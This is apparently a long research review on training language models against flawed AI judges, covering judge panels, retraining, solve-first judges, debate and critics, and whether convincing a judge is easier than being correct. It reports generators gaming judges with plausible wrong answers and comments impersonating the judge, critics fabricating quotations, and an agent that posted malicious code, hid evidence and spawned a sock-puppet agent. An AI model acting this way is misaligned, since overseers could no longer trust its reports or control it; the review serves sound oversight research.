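The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved, even though nobody had optimized the items against the judges. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of that shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the main dataset, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

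Optimization can make the judges' shared errors more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a generator trained on the average verdict of four models, including the generator itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics improved, then declined, while the combined reward kept rising.

### A panel that has to be unanimous

Zhou tested a stricter ensemble, which accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted it. Before self-grading training, this ensemble accepted 44% of the generator's wrong answers. After the generator had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the ensemble accepted 55% in one run and an average of 65% over three. In the 55% run, Llama, the strictest of the three judges, accepted 57% alone, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. If the judges had erred independently at their individual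 rates, the ensemble would have accepted 47%.

Zhou then used the unanimous verdict as the training reward. On a smaller set of problems, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The effect extended beyond the panel, since a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Zhou explains this with a model in which all the judges respond to one shared signal, the plausibility of an answer. The more plausible a wrong answer is, the more likely each judge is to accept it, and all the judges are almost certain to accept the most plausible wrong answers. The developer may combine the verdicts by any monotone rule, meaning one in which an additional acceptance never turns approval into rejection, as long as the rule accepts any answer that every judge accepts. Majority voting and unanimity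 both qualify.

No such rule can reject the most plausible errors. If each of three judges accepts a certain wrong answer 99% of the time, the chance that at least one rejects it is at most 3%. All three therefore accept it at least 97% of the time, and so does any rule that accepts unanimously approved answers. The panel's acceptance rate approaches 100% as the individual judges' rates do.

Optimization that makes wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the false-positive rate of a panel with a monotone rule. Each judge's vote can be modeled by drawing an independent random number between 0 and 1, with the judge accepting if the number is below its acceptance probability for that answer. A more plausible answer raises these probabilities, so with the same random numbers, a judge's vote can change only from rejection to acceptance. Under a monotone rule, the same is then true of the panel's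 verdict.

| Each of three judges accepts | Majority accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 22% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The table shows that, if judges err independently at a given level of plausibility, requiring unanimous approval gives good protection against moderately plausible errors but almost no protection against the most plausible ones. A non-monotone rule could treat unanimous approval as suspicious, but it would also reject the most plausible correct answers.

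The result depends on the judges sharing one signal. If one judge favored long answers and another favored short ones, an answer could not easily become more plausible to both. A judge might also reject some wrong answers however plausible they looked, for example because it ran the program it was judging. In Zhou's data, the correlations between the judges' acceptances of wrong answers were between 0.29 and 0.38. The judges therefore had something in common, but one signal may not explain all their verdicts. With a 73% acceptance rate, the generator had moved toward the theorem's limit without reaching it.

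### Stopping before the decline

If true quality rises before it falls, a developer can avoid the decline by stopping training at the peak, and a KL penalty often has a similar effect. But the judge's score keeps rising past the peak, so the developer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Finding the peak requires knowing which answers are correct for at least a sample of questions. Suppose accuracy falls from 50% to 45% between two checkpoints. A reviewer would need to check about 1,600 independent answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions at both checkpoints would reduce that number.

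Stopping early also leaves the judge's errors in place, and accuracy may never reach a useful peak. In Zhou's self-grading experiment, accuracy stayed flat while acceptance rose, so stopping at any point would have gained no accuracy. A developer who can check thousands of answers may do better to retrain the judge on them.

### Labeling what the generator writes now

A reward model usually learns from labels on the original generator's answers. After optimization, the developer can collect labels on the new answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a small generator and a gold judge that supplied the labels. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every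 method they tried.

Training the reward model on labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones, probably because a reward model trained only on recent answers can become vulnerable again to earlier exploits. Restarting the generator from its original version in each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's version, because a generator that was overoptimized early often failed to recover.

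This process can become an arms race, because correcting one error leaves the generator free to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to make the judge reject one planted pattern, the generator still exploited a different one in at least three of four runs. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a generator and judge that adapt to each other may settle into exploitation that is harder to see.

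Each round also needs new labels, and how many depends heavily on which answers people label. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied trivia questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The generator could give either the correct answer or the user's, and it initially gave the user's 3.1% of the time. Optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this error rate to 37.7%.

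The researchers corrected the judge's scores on labeled answers and optimized again. With 256 labels on the generator's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labels fell on correct answers. They then used "envelope sampling", which samples answers from a generator already optimized against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to its rarer answers. With 256 of these labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labeling every possible answer took about 450 draws by this method and more than 14,000 by ordinary sampling. The correction applied only to the labeled answers. A trained judge might also learn about similar answers, so it could need fewer labels in practice.

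Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes written from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge rewarded complete notes, even when they included invented vital signs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labeled eight notes in place of a physician, and another model revised the judge's rubric based on those labels. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so there was an 88% chance that a set of eight ordinary notes would include no such note.

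| | Before training | Judge revised with ordinary notes | Judge revised with envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

### Updating the judge without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that avoids the cost of labeling by updating the reward model during training without new human judgments. R2M gives the reward model the generator's internal activations as an additional input. After each training step, it trains the reward model to rank the highest-scoring answer in each group above the lowest-scoring one. Only a small part of the reward model changes, so the updates take little compute.

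With R2M, an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator's length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, and another generator's win rate on summarization rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. A similar method without the activations helped much less, so the activations probably carry useful information. But the training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if a convincing wrong answer gets the highest score in its group, the update trains the reward model to favor it even more.

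### Searching for errors in advance

A developer can also look for answers that fool the judge before the generator finds them, and train the judge to reject them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a system that does this. The system made later reinforcement learning more stable and improved its results, but used about three times the usual amount of computation. Because it relies on an ensemble to recognize overrated answers, it can miss answers that every reward model in the ensemble overrates.

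In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), generators trained against such hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge tended to prefer their answers. Stronger adversarial training brought no clear further improvement.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploitation from the reward model's internal activations. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Reward hacking also transferred between domains, as a model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic.

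Developers can remove some known errors without retraining, as Fein and colleagues did with length bias. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of paired good and exploitative answers to find the directions in a reward model's activations that distinguish the two, then removes those directions from the weights that turn activations into a score. On a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, this method worked better than fine-tuning across eight reward models, but it still needs examples of the errors to be removed.

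### When the labeler makes the same mistake

Retraining a judge on people's labels trains it to agree with those people, including when they are wrong. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people approved about 70% of the wrong answers about stories from the generator trained with the general reward model. If a developer collected such verdicts on 1,000 similar wrong answers, about 700 of the answers would be labeled correct, and the new judge would be trained to accept them. Even if the judge learned to reject the other 300, further optimization could shift the generator toward answers like the 700. Asking several people about each answer would correct only the mistakes they make independently.

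The retraining experiments mostly leave this problem out. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold judge to label answers and to measure success, so an error by that judge could not count as a failure. In the experiment with clinical notes, the gold judge was GPT-5.6 Terra. If it had missed invented vital signs, the revised judge would probably have kept rewarding them, and the quality scores would not have revealed the error.

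## Judges that solve first and judges helped by a critic

Two further fixes give the judge information that the generator does not control. In one, the judge works out its own answer before assessing the generator's. In the other, a second model looks for flaws in the generator's answer and reports them to the judge.

### Answering before comparing

A judge told to check answers for itself can still accept most wrong ones. In Zhou's self-grading experiments, the judge's standard instructions told it to solve each problem independently, yet it accepted about 90% of the trained generator's wrong answers. A stronger instruction, to recompute the solution and reject the answer when uncertain, lowered the rate only to 71.9%.

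Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, which passed only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the generator's answer the whole time. A Llama judge accepted only 3.5% of the wrong answers under this procedure, and its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

A short argument limits the false-positive rate of such a judge. If the generator's answer is wrong and the judge accepts it, the judge must have arrived at the same wrong answer. Therefore, on the problems that the generator gets wrong,

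false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on those problems).

This holds however the judge reached its answer. To use the limit, a developer needs to know the judge's accuracy. The obvious way to measure it is to have the judge solve the problems alone, but that figure applies only if the judge's answer does not depend on the generator's, as Zhou's proof assumes. A judge that is swayed by the wrong answers it sees makes more mistakes than it would alone.

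Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit on its false-positive rate at about 7%. When it was told to recompute the answers, its false-positive rate was ten times that limit. Either the generator's answers influenced the judge's solutions, or the judge didn't actually solve the problems.

Average accuracy can make the limit look stricter than it is, because the problems that the generator gets wrong may also be hard for the judge. Suppose a generator is wrong on 100 of 1,000 problems and the judge solves 93% of the 1,000. If all 70 of the judge's mistakes fell among those 100 problems, the limit would be 70%. Zhou's generator was wrong on about 80% of the problems, so the limit there could be at most about 9%.

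Hiding the generator's answer from the judge guarantees that the judge's own solution is independent of it. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems this way, the matching rule accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. The rate for wrong answers was the same before and after the generator trained against the ordinary judge.

When Zhou also used this procedure as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy hardly changed. With Gemma as the generator and a Qwen judge that solved each problem first, exploitation occurred in none of three runs, compared with two of three under self-grading with the same random seeds.

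The same Qwen judge accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from those two self-grading runs when it scored them directly, but 1% or less when it solved the problems first. It could use up to 2,048 tokens to solve a problem and only 256 for an ordinary verdict, so some of this improvement may come from the extra computation.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

A judge that solves the problem first can approve only an answer it has also produced, so it loses the advantage that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. This mattered little in Zhou's mathematics experiments, because the generator, without its usual reasoning, was far worse at the task than the judge. A developer with a judge that solves 93% of the problems could use the judge's answers as an answer key.

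On harder problems, a judge that solves first rejects many correct answers. If it solves 30% of the problems, and its successes are independent of the generator's, it accepts only about 30% of correct answers. The reward also favors any answer that matches the judge's, so training can teach the generator the judge's mistakes.

The false-positive rate for such a judge can be at most 70%. It is usually lower, because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake as the generator, and most problems have many possible wrong answers. A question with two options, like the one about the Belphins, has only one wrong answer, so a judge that chooses it will accept every wrong response to that question.

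The matching rule also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, but two correct programs rarely match line by line. For the best-of-16 test on programming problems, Zhou had the judge sketch its own algorithm and then decide whether the generator's program was correct, which avoided this limit. In a stricter version, the judge had to write a complete program first. The table shows the judge–truth gaps for both versions.

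| Judge | Scores the program directly | Sketches an algorithm first | Writes a program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 0.308 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3 14B | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge improved, but a considerable gap remained. The smallest judge got worse because it compared the generator's programs with its own solutions, most of which were wrong.

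### Why a critic might help

A judge that cannot solve a problem may still be able to check a specific objection to a proposed solution. This is the idea behind debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward by winning. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

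One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The rules also require it to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The model must then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

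In a debate, a liar must defend every part of a false claim, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in each round. Irving and colleagues prove that when both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions it can check directly. They offer the result as an analogy, since the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. They also worry that human judges might keep false beliefs or fail to follow the arguments.

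Early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge choose between two given answers. In the setup described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. The baseline is a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges in this setting became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as measured by how often they won. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters arguing for the correct answer more than it helped their opponents.

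Khan and colleagues optimized their debaters by selecting among outputs, without training them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first success with training, after an earlier attempt failed to make judges significantly more accurate. In a related approach, prover–verifier training, a single model learns to convince a checker and has no opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues that used this approach to make models' outputs easier to follow.

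### Training a generator and its critic together

In these experiments, the debaters argued for answers they had not chosen. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic makes the generator's own answers more accurate. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge solved about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems. The generator solved slightly fewer at first but soon surpassed the judge.

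The generator wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a short argument against it. The judge read both and gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The same model played generator and critic and trained on both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that based the reward on them.

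| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's correlation with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Ground truth | 77.3% | – |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the other two peaks. Accuracy leveled off near its highest value with a critic, whereas without one it declined after its peak while the reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the 2.1-point gain because the developer no longer has to find the peak.

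Training against the judge alone produced crude exploits. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The generator did not develop these exploits when training included a critic, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

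Some of the stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles balanced, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator to write solutions. The generator with a critic had therefore probably changed less by any given step than the one without. But the higher peak is evidence that slower training isn't the whole explanation, and so is the lack of clear improvement in either role after about 40% of training. A run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would have tested this more directly.

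Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critic alone protected this weaker judge less well. When the generator could also answer the critic, its accuracy nearly matched its accuracy in the run with the stronger judge and a critic.

Two fixes that didn't use a critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the generator exploited it faster than before. Requiring numbered steps, which should have made solutions easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

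### When the critic misleads the judge

A critic rewarded for persuading the judge can also learn to exploit it. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. They write in their summary of the work that accuracy then collapsed. They prevented this by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Such a limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They expect that debate training without such constraints will by default lead to exploitation of the judge.

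Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received no reward for doing so and rarely did it by late in training. Against the weakened judge, it made up quotations, attributed them to the generator's solution, and wrote in capital letters.

The researchers tolerate this because they deploy only the generator, and its best response to an aggressive critic is a solution with no flaws. The argument depends on the judge accepting true objections more often than false ones. If both succeed equally often, a correct solution earns no more than a wrong one, and training does not push the generator toward correct solutions.

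Kenton and colleagues report that concurrent work by Wells and colleagues had a similar problem. That work used easier mathematics problems and a generator whose reasoning the researchers had cut short. The generator became more accurate, but its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Accuracy can thus improve while the judge gets worse, as long as correct solutions still win somewhat more often than wrong ones.

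It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n selection as a substitute for training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model acted as judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when the judge saw no critique, but raised it when the judge also saw an ordinary critique. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no further detectable difference.

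Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that did not train alongside the generator gave no benefit. The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Best-of-n picks a solution separately for each question, whereas a generator trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to it.

In Arcadia Alignment's programming tests, critiques worked best when they included a specific input on which the program failed. One problem asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. After reading a vague critique of a program that used a wrong formula, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. When another critique stated that the right value for a network with two arms of length one is 4, not the 6 that the formula gives, the judge's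 estimate fell to zero.

The right value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and crossing from there to the other end takes 4 more on average. The critique included an input that exposes the error, but its arithmetic was wrong and the judge did not notice. A false counterexample to a correct program might have been just as convincing.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate improved on a single adviser only when the judge was capable enough. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The second condition failed in the example of the star-shaped network.

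### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, the opponent has to know which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often build what they call obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can locate the flaw.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that no factor is below some number X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which. Someone who could always tell which could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range.

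Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But human debaters built arguments with the same weakness for every physics question in their study. The debater chooses a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. Together the subclaims support the wrong answer, and some of them will be false. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. A long honest argument looks almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks is correct.

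This undermines the hope that debate can verify arguments of any length. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem with protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computation, but these require the debaters to write out the complete argument.

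The prover–estimator protocol, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, keeps debates short by changing the opponent's task. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability of each. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability, and the prover gains nothing by disputing any of them. The researchers prove that the estimator can do this with computation comparable to the prover's.

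The protocol can also reject true claims. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the estimator gives each a 99% probability. If the steps are independent, the whole proof appears to have only a 37% chance of being correct, although each estimate is off by one percentage point. The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest prover wins only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. An argument can be stable if it rests on several independent pieces of evidence. Three additional authors found and corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

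In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, Barnes praised the theory but said that the protocol does not solve the original examples. The difficulty was always to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both leaves many true claims unproved. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. It is not known how often real questions have stable arguments.

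In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou describe the first full test of the protocol with reinforcement learning, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

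## Whether convincing a judge is easier than being correct

Training against a flawed judge made some generators more correct and others only more convincing. A common explanation for the failures is that convincing a judge is easier than being correct. The argument that training will therefore favor convincing wrong answers has four premises:

1. The judge accepts some wrong answers.
2. Optimization can find them.
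3. Finding them takes less effort than finding correct answers.
4. Training rewards an accepted wrong answer as much as an accepted correct one.

The premise about effort is the most disputed, but the others can fail too.

Nearly every learned judge accepts some wrong answers, and making a judge more capable does not guarantee that it will stop. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike notes that even superhuman Go programs have simple exploits.

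Whether optimization finds errors that convince the judge depends on the kind of error. It doesn't have to search for fluent mistakes, because the generator already makes them. Empty answers can be so rare that training never reinforces them, as in the runs where Lyu and colleagues didn't plant any.

Training gives every answer the judge accepts the same reward, whether or not it is correct. But a useful judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so correct answers receive more reward on average. Optimization can remove most of that advantage. When Zhou trained a generator against a panel of three judges that had to agree, the panel at first accepted correct answers 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones. After training, the difference was 6 points, so the generator had little more reward to gain from being correct.

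### Easy tasks, hard tasks and impossible ones

A simple way to compare the effort is to count attempts. If c is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, then on average

attempts per accepted correct answer = 1 / (c × true-positive rate)

attempts per accepted wrong answer = 1 / ((1 − c) × false-positive rate).

The table uses a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

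| Task | Generator's accuracy | Attempts per accepted correct answer | Attempts per accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the generator | 95% | 1.2 | 200 |
| At the edge of its ability | 10% | 11 | 11 |
| Beyond its ability | 0.01% | 11,000 | 10 |

On the easy task, the simplest way to convince the judge is to be correct. The generator is rewarded for about 170 correct answers for every wrong one, so training mostly reinforces correct answers. This is probably why the model that OpenAI trained to report on its own work was honest.

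On problems at the edge of the generator's ability, the judge rewards correct and wrong answers equally often. The outcome then depends on which kind of success carries over better to other problems. A sound method of calculation helps with many problems, but so does a persuasive way of presenting a faulty calculation.

When a task is beyond the generator's ability, almost all the rewards go to wrong answers, so the generator can learn only what distinguishes the wrong answers the judge accepts from those it rejects. The original story experiments by Wen and colleagues were close to this case because the generator could not see most of the story. Its accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text.

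Yue and Vance rewarded the generator for answering "I don't know", which gives it an alternative to answering wrongly. This works only until its wrong answers become convincing enough to get a higher average reward than abstaining.

Most collections of problems mix all these levels of difficulty, so average accuracy can be misleading. Wang's larger generator solved 61% of held-out problems at the start. After 150 steps of training against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge accepted 90% of the generator's answers to these problems, up from 69%, while the generator's accuracy fell to 59%. Acceptance therefore rose 21 points, whereas the same number of steps with ground truth as the reward raised accuracy by about 5 points. A likely reason for the difference is that the judge already accepted most of the generator's correct answers, so further approval had to come mainly from problems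 the generator got wrong, many of which may have been too hard for it.

### A judge that accepts no wrong proofs

In the limiting case of a proof checker, convincing the judge is no easier than being correct because, apart from software bugs, the checker never accepts an invalid proof. A generator that can't prove a theorem earns no reward and learns nothing from the attempt, instead of learning to mislead.

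The weak point is then the statement that the generator has to prove. The lecture notes *Program Verification* (2007) explain that proving a program correct for all possible inputs requires a formal specification, which states what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. For example, a developer who wants a program that sorts a list might specify only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and it is shorter than a real sorting program and easier to prove correct. Convincing the checker is therefore easier than doing what the developer wanted, even though every step of the proof is valid. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

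Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the developer intended, and that judge can make mistakes. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can examine it closely. It also helps if the developer writes the statement and the generator cannot change it. If the generator translates the problem into formal language, optimization can favor translations that are easy to prove but subtly wrong.

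### Whether checking is easier than doing

Convincing a judge can be easier than being correct even if, as Leike's principle holds, evaluation is easier than generation. The principle compares the judge's effort with the generator's, while the first claim compares two things the generator could do. Suppose an honest paper takes 1,000 hours to write, a paper with invented data takes 100, and a review takes 12. Reviewing is much faster than writing either paper, but if the reviewers never check the data, inventing it is still the fastest way to get published.

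Critics also dispute the principle itself, that checking a solution is easier than producing one. One counterexample comes from computability theory. It is easy to write a program that halts, or eventually stops running, but no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether it halts. Leike gives a similar example from cryptography. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

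Defenders of the principle reply that a developer does not have to accept arbitrary programs. A developer who wants a program that halts can reject any that does not obviously halt, such as one with a complicated loop. Similarly, someone who orders a plank at least two meters long can send back one that is too close to two meters to be sure.

This reply works when the judge can tell which cases are doubtful, but a convincing wrong answer does not look doubtful. Even when Zhou told a judge to reject solutions it was uncertain about, the judge accepted most of the trained generator's wrong answers.

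A better reply is to make the generator supply evidence that the judge can check. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives a formal model in which finding true statements about a program is harder than checking proposed ones, such as that a certain variable is never negative. A generator that has to prove that its program halts therefore cannot succeed just by writing a program that nobody understands. This works only where answers can come with such proofs, and most advice, essays and research plans cannot.

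Defenders also point out that a security flaw is easy to confirm once someone has found it, which is part of the case for debate. But confirming one flaw does not show that there are no others. A developer who fixes every reported flaw until the reports stop relies on the critic to have found them all.

Leike qualifies the slogan. The essay leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot safely run the code, and suggests that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In one of the essay's examples, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training plants a hidden weakness in a model, and a careful reviewer who does not know this trick might approve the training code. Leike accepts that optimizing any measure of research quality too hard will eventually produce research that "looks compelling but is fundamentally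 flawed", but expects imperfect measures to be useful for a while before that happens.

### Generators that aim for approval

In most of the experiments, the generator wrote answers and training reinforced the ones that the judge accepted. A more capable system might instead predict how the judge will react to different answers and choose the one with the best predicted verdict. Such a system would deliberately look for any errors by the judge that it could predict.

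Developers have some protection when a generator rarely writes answers that fool its judge. They would lose it if the generator understood the judge, because it could then choose such an answer the first time one was useful, however rarely it had written one before. The planning ability that helps it find correct answers would also help it find the judge's mistakes.

Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should avoid building systems whose goal is to get a high grade. They doubt that any grader, human or machine, can stay reliable when an intelligent system is searching for its errors. Making the grader more capable as the system improves may not help, because the system also gets better at understanding how the grader works.

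This is an argument against a certain kind of goal, and it does not rule out using a grader in training. A model that a grader has rewarded for good work might come to pursue good work for its own sake, just as a student can learn to care about a subject in a course with exams. Comparing three plans is also much less risky than searching through billions. But nobody yet knows how to ensure that training produces the intended goal instead of a desire for high grades.

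In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and co-proposed debate, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to the article, RLHF rewards a model for scoring well, not for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of its actions. It also created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

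The agent was trying to work out what would convince a human reviewer, the ability that the argument about approval-seeking systems assumes. But the maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task, not the judge that had trained it, so the case does not show that training for approval caused the behavior.

Christiano still thinks better judges are worth building. In an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down, so those few generations might pass quickly.

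### What greater capability changes

A more capable generator finds correct answers more easily, but it can also write more convincing wrong ones. Whether its accepted answers become more reliable depends on which ability grows faster:

accepted correct answers per accepted wrong one = (c / (1 − c)) × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Suppose a generator is correct half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts nine correct answers for each wrong one. If a better generator is correct 80% of the time and its mistakes are no more convincing, the ratio rises to 36. If the judge instead accepts 40% of the better generator's mistakes, the ratio is 9 again, so the judge's approval is no more trustworthy than before, even though the generator is more accurate. If the judge accepts 60% of them, the ratio falls to 6.

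A developer can also improve the judge. One measure of a judge's resistance to being fooled is how far the generator has to move from its starting point, in KL divergence, before its wrong answers become much more convincing. Wang's smaller generator moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats before the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's false-positive rate had risen 30% of the way to 100%. The larger generator moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats before the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate had risen by the same proportion. Against the 7-billion-parameter judge, the two generators had to move about equally far, although the uncertainty allows for almost a twofold difference. The more capable generator did not clearly fool the judge more easily, but both generators were small and close in size.

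Even if every existing task becomes easier as models improve, developers will use the better models for harder tasks. Some of these tasks will again be at or beyond the limit of the generator's ability, and human judges will probably find the answers harder to check too.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Studies of persuasion offer some evidence about how the abilities to convince and to be correct develop in larger models. Early AI systems could not match professional debaters, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that newer ones are better than human experts at changing people's views on social and political issues. The study's human persuaders included four world debating champions.

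Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured accuracy as well as persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with statements about it before and after. The researchers then used a language model with web search to check more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

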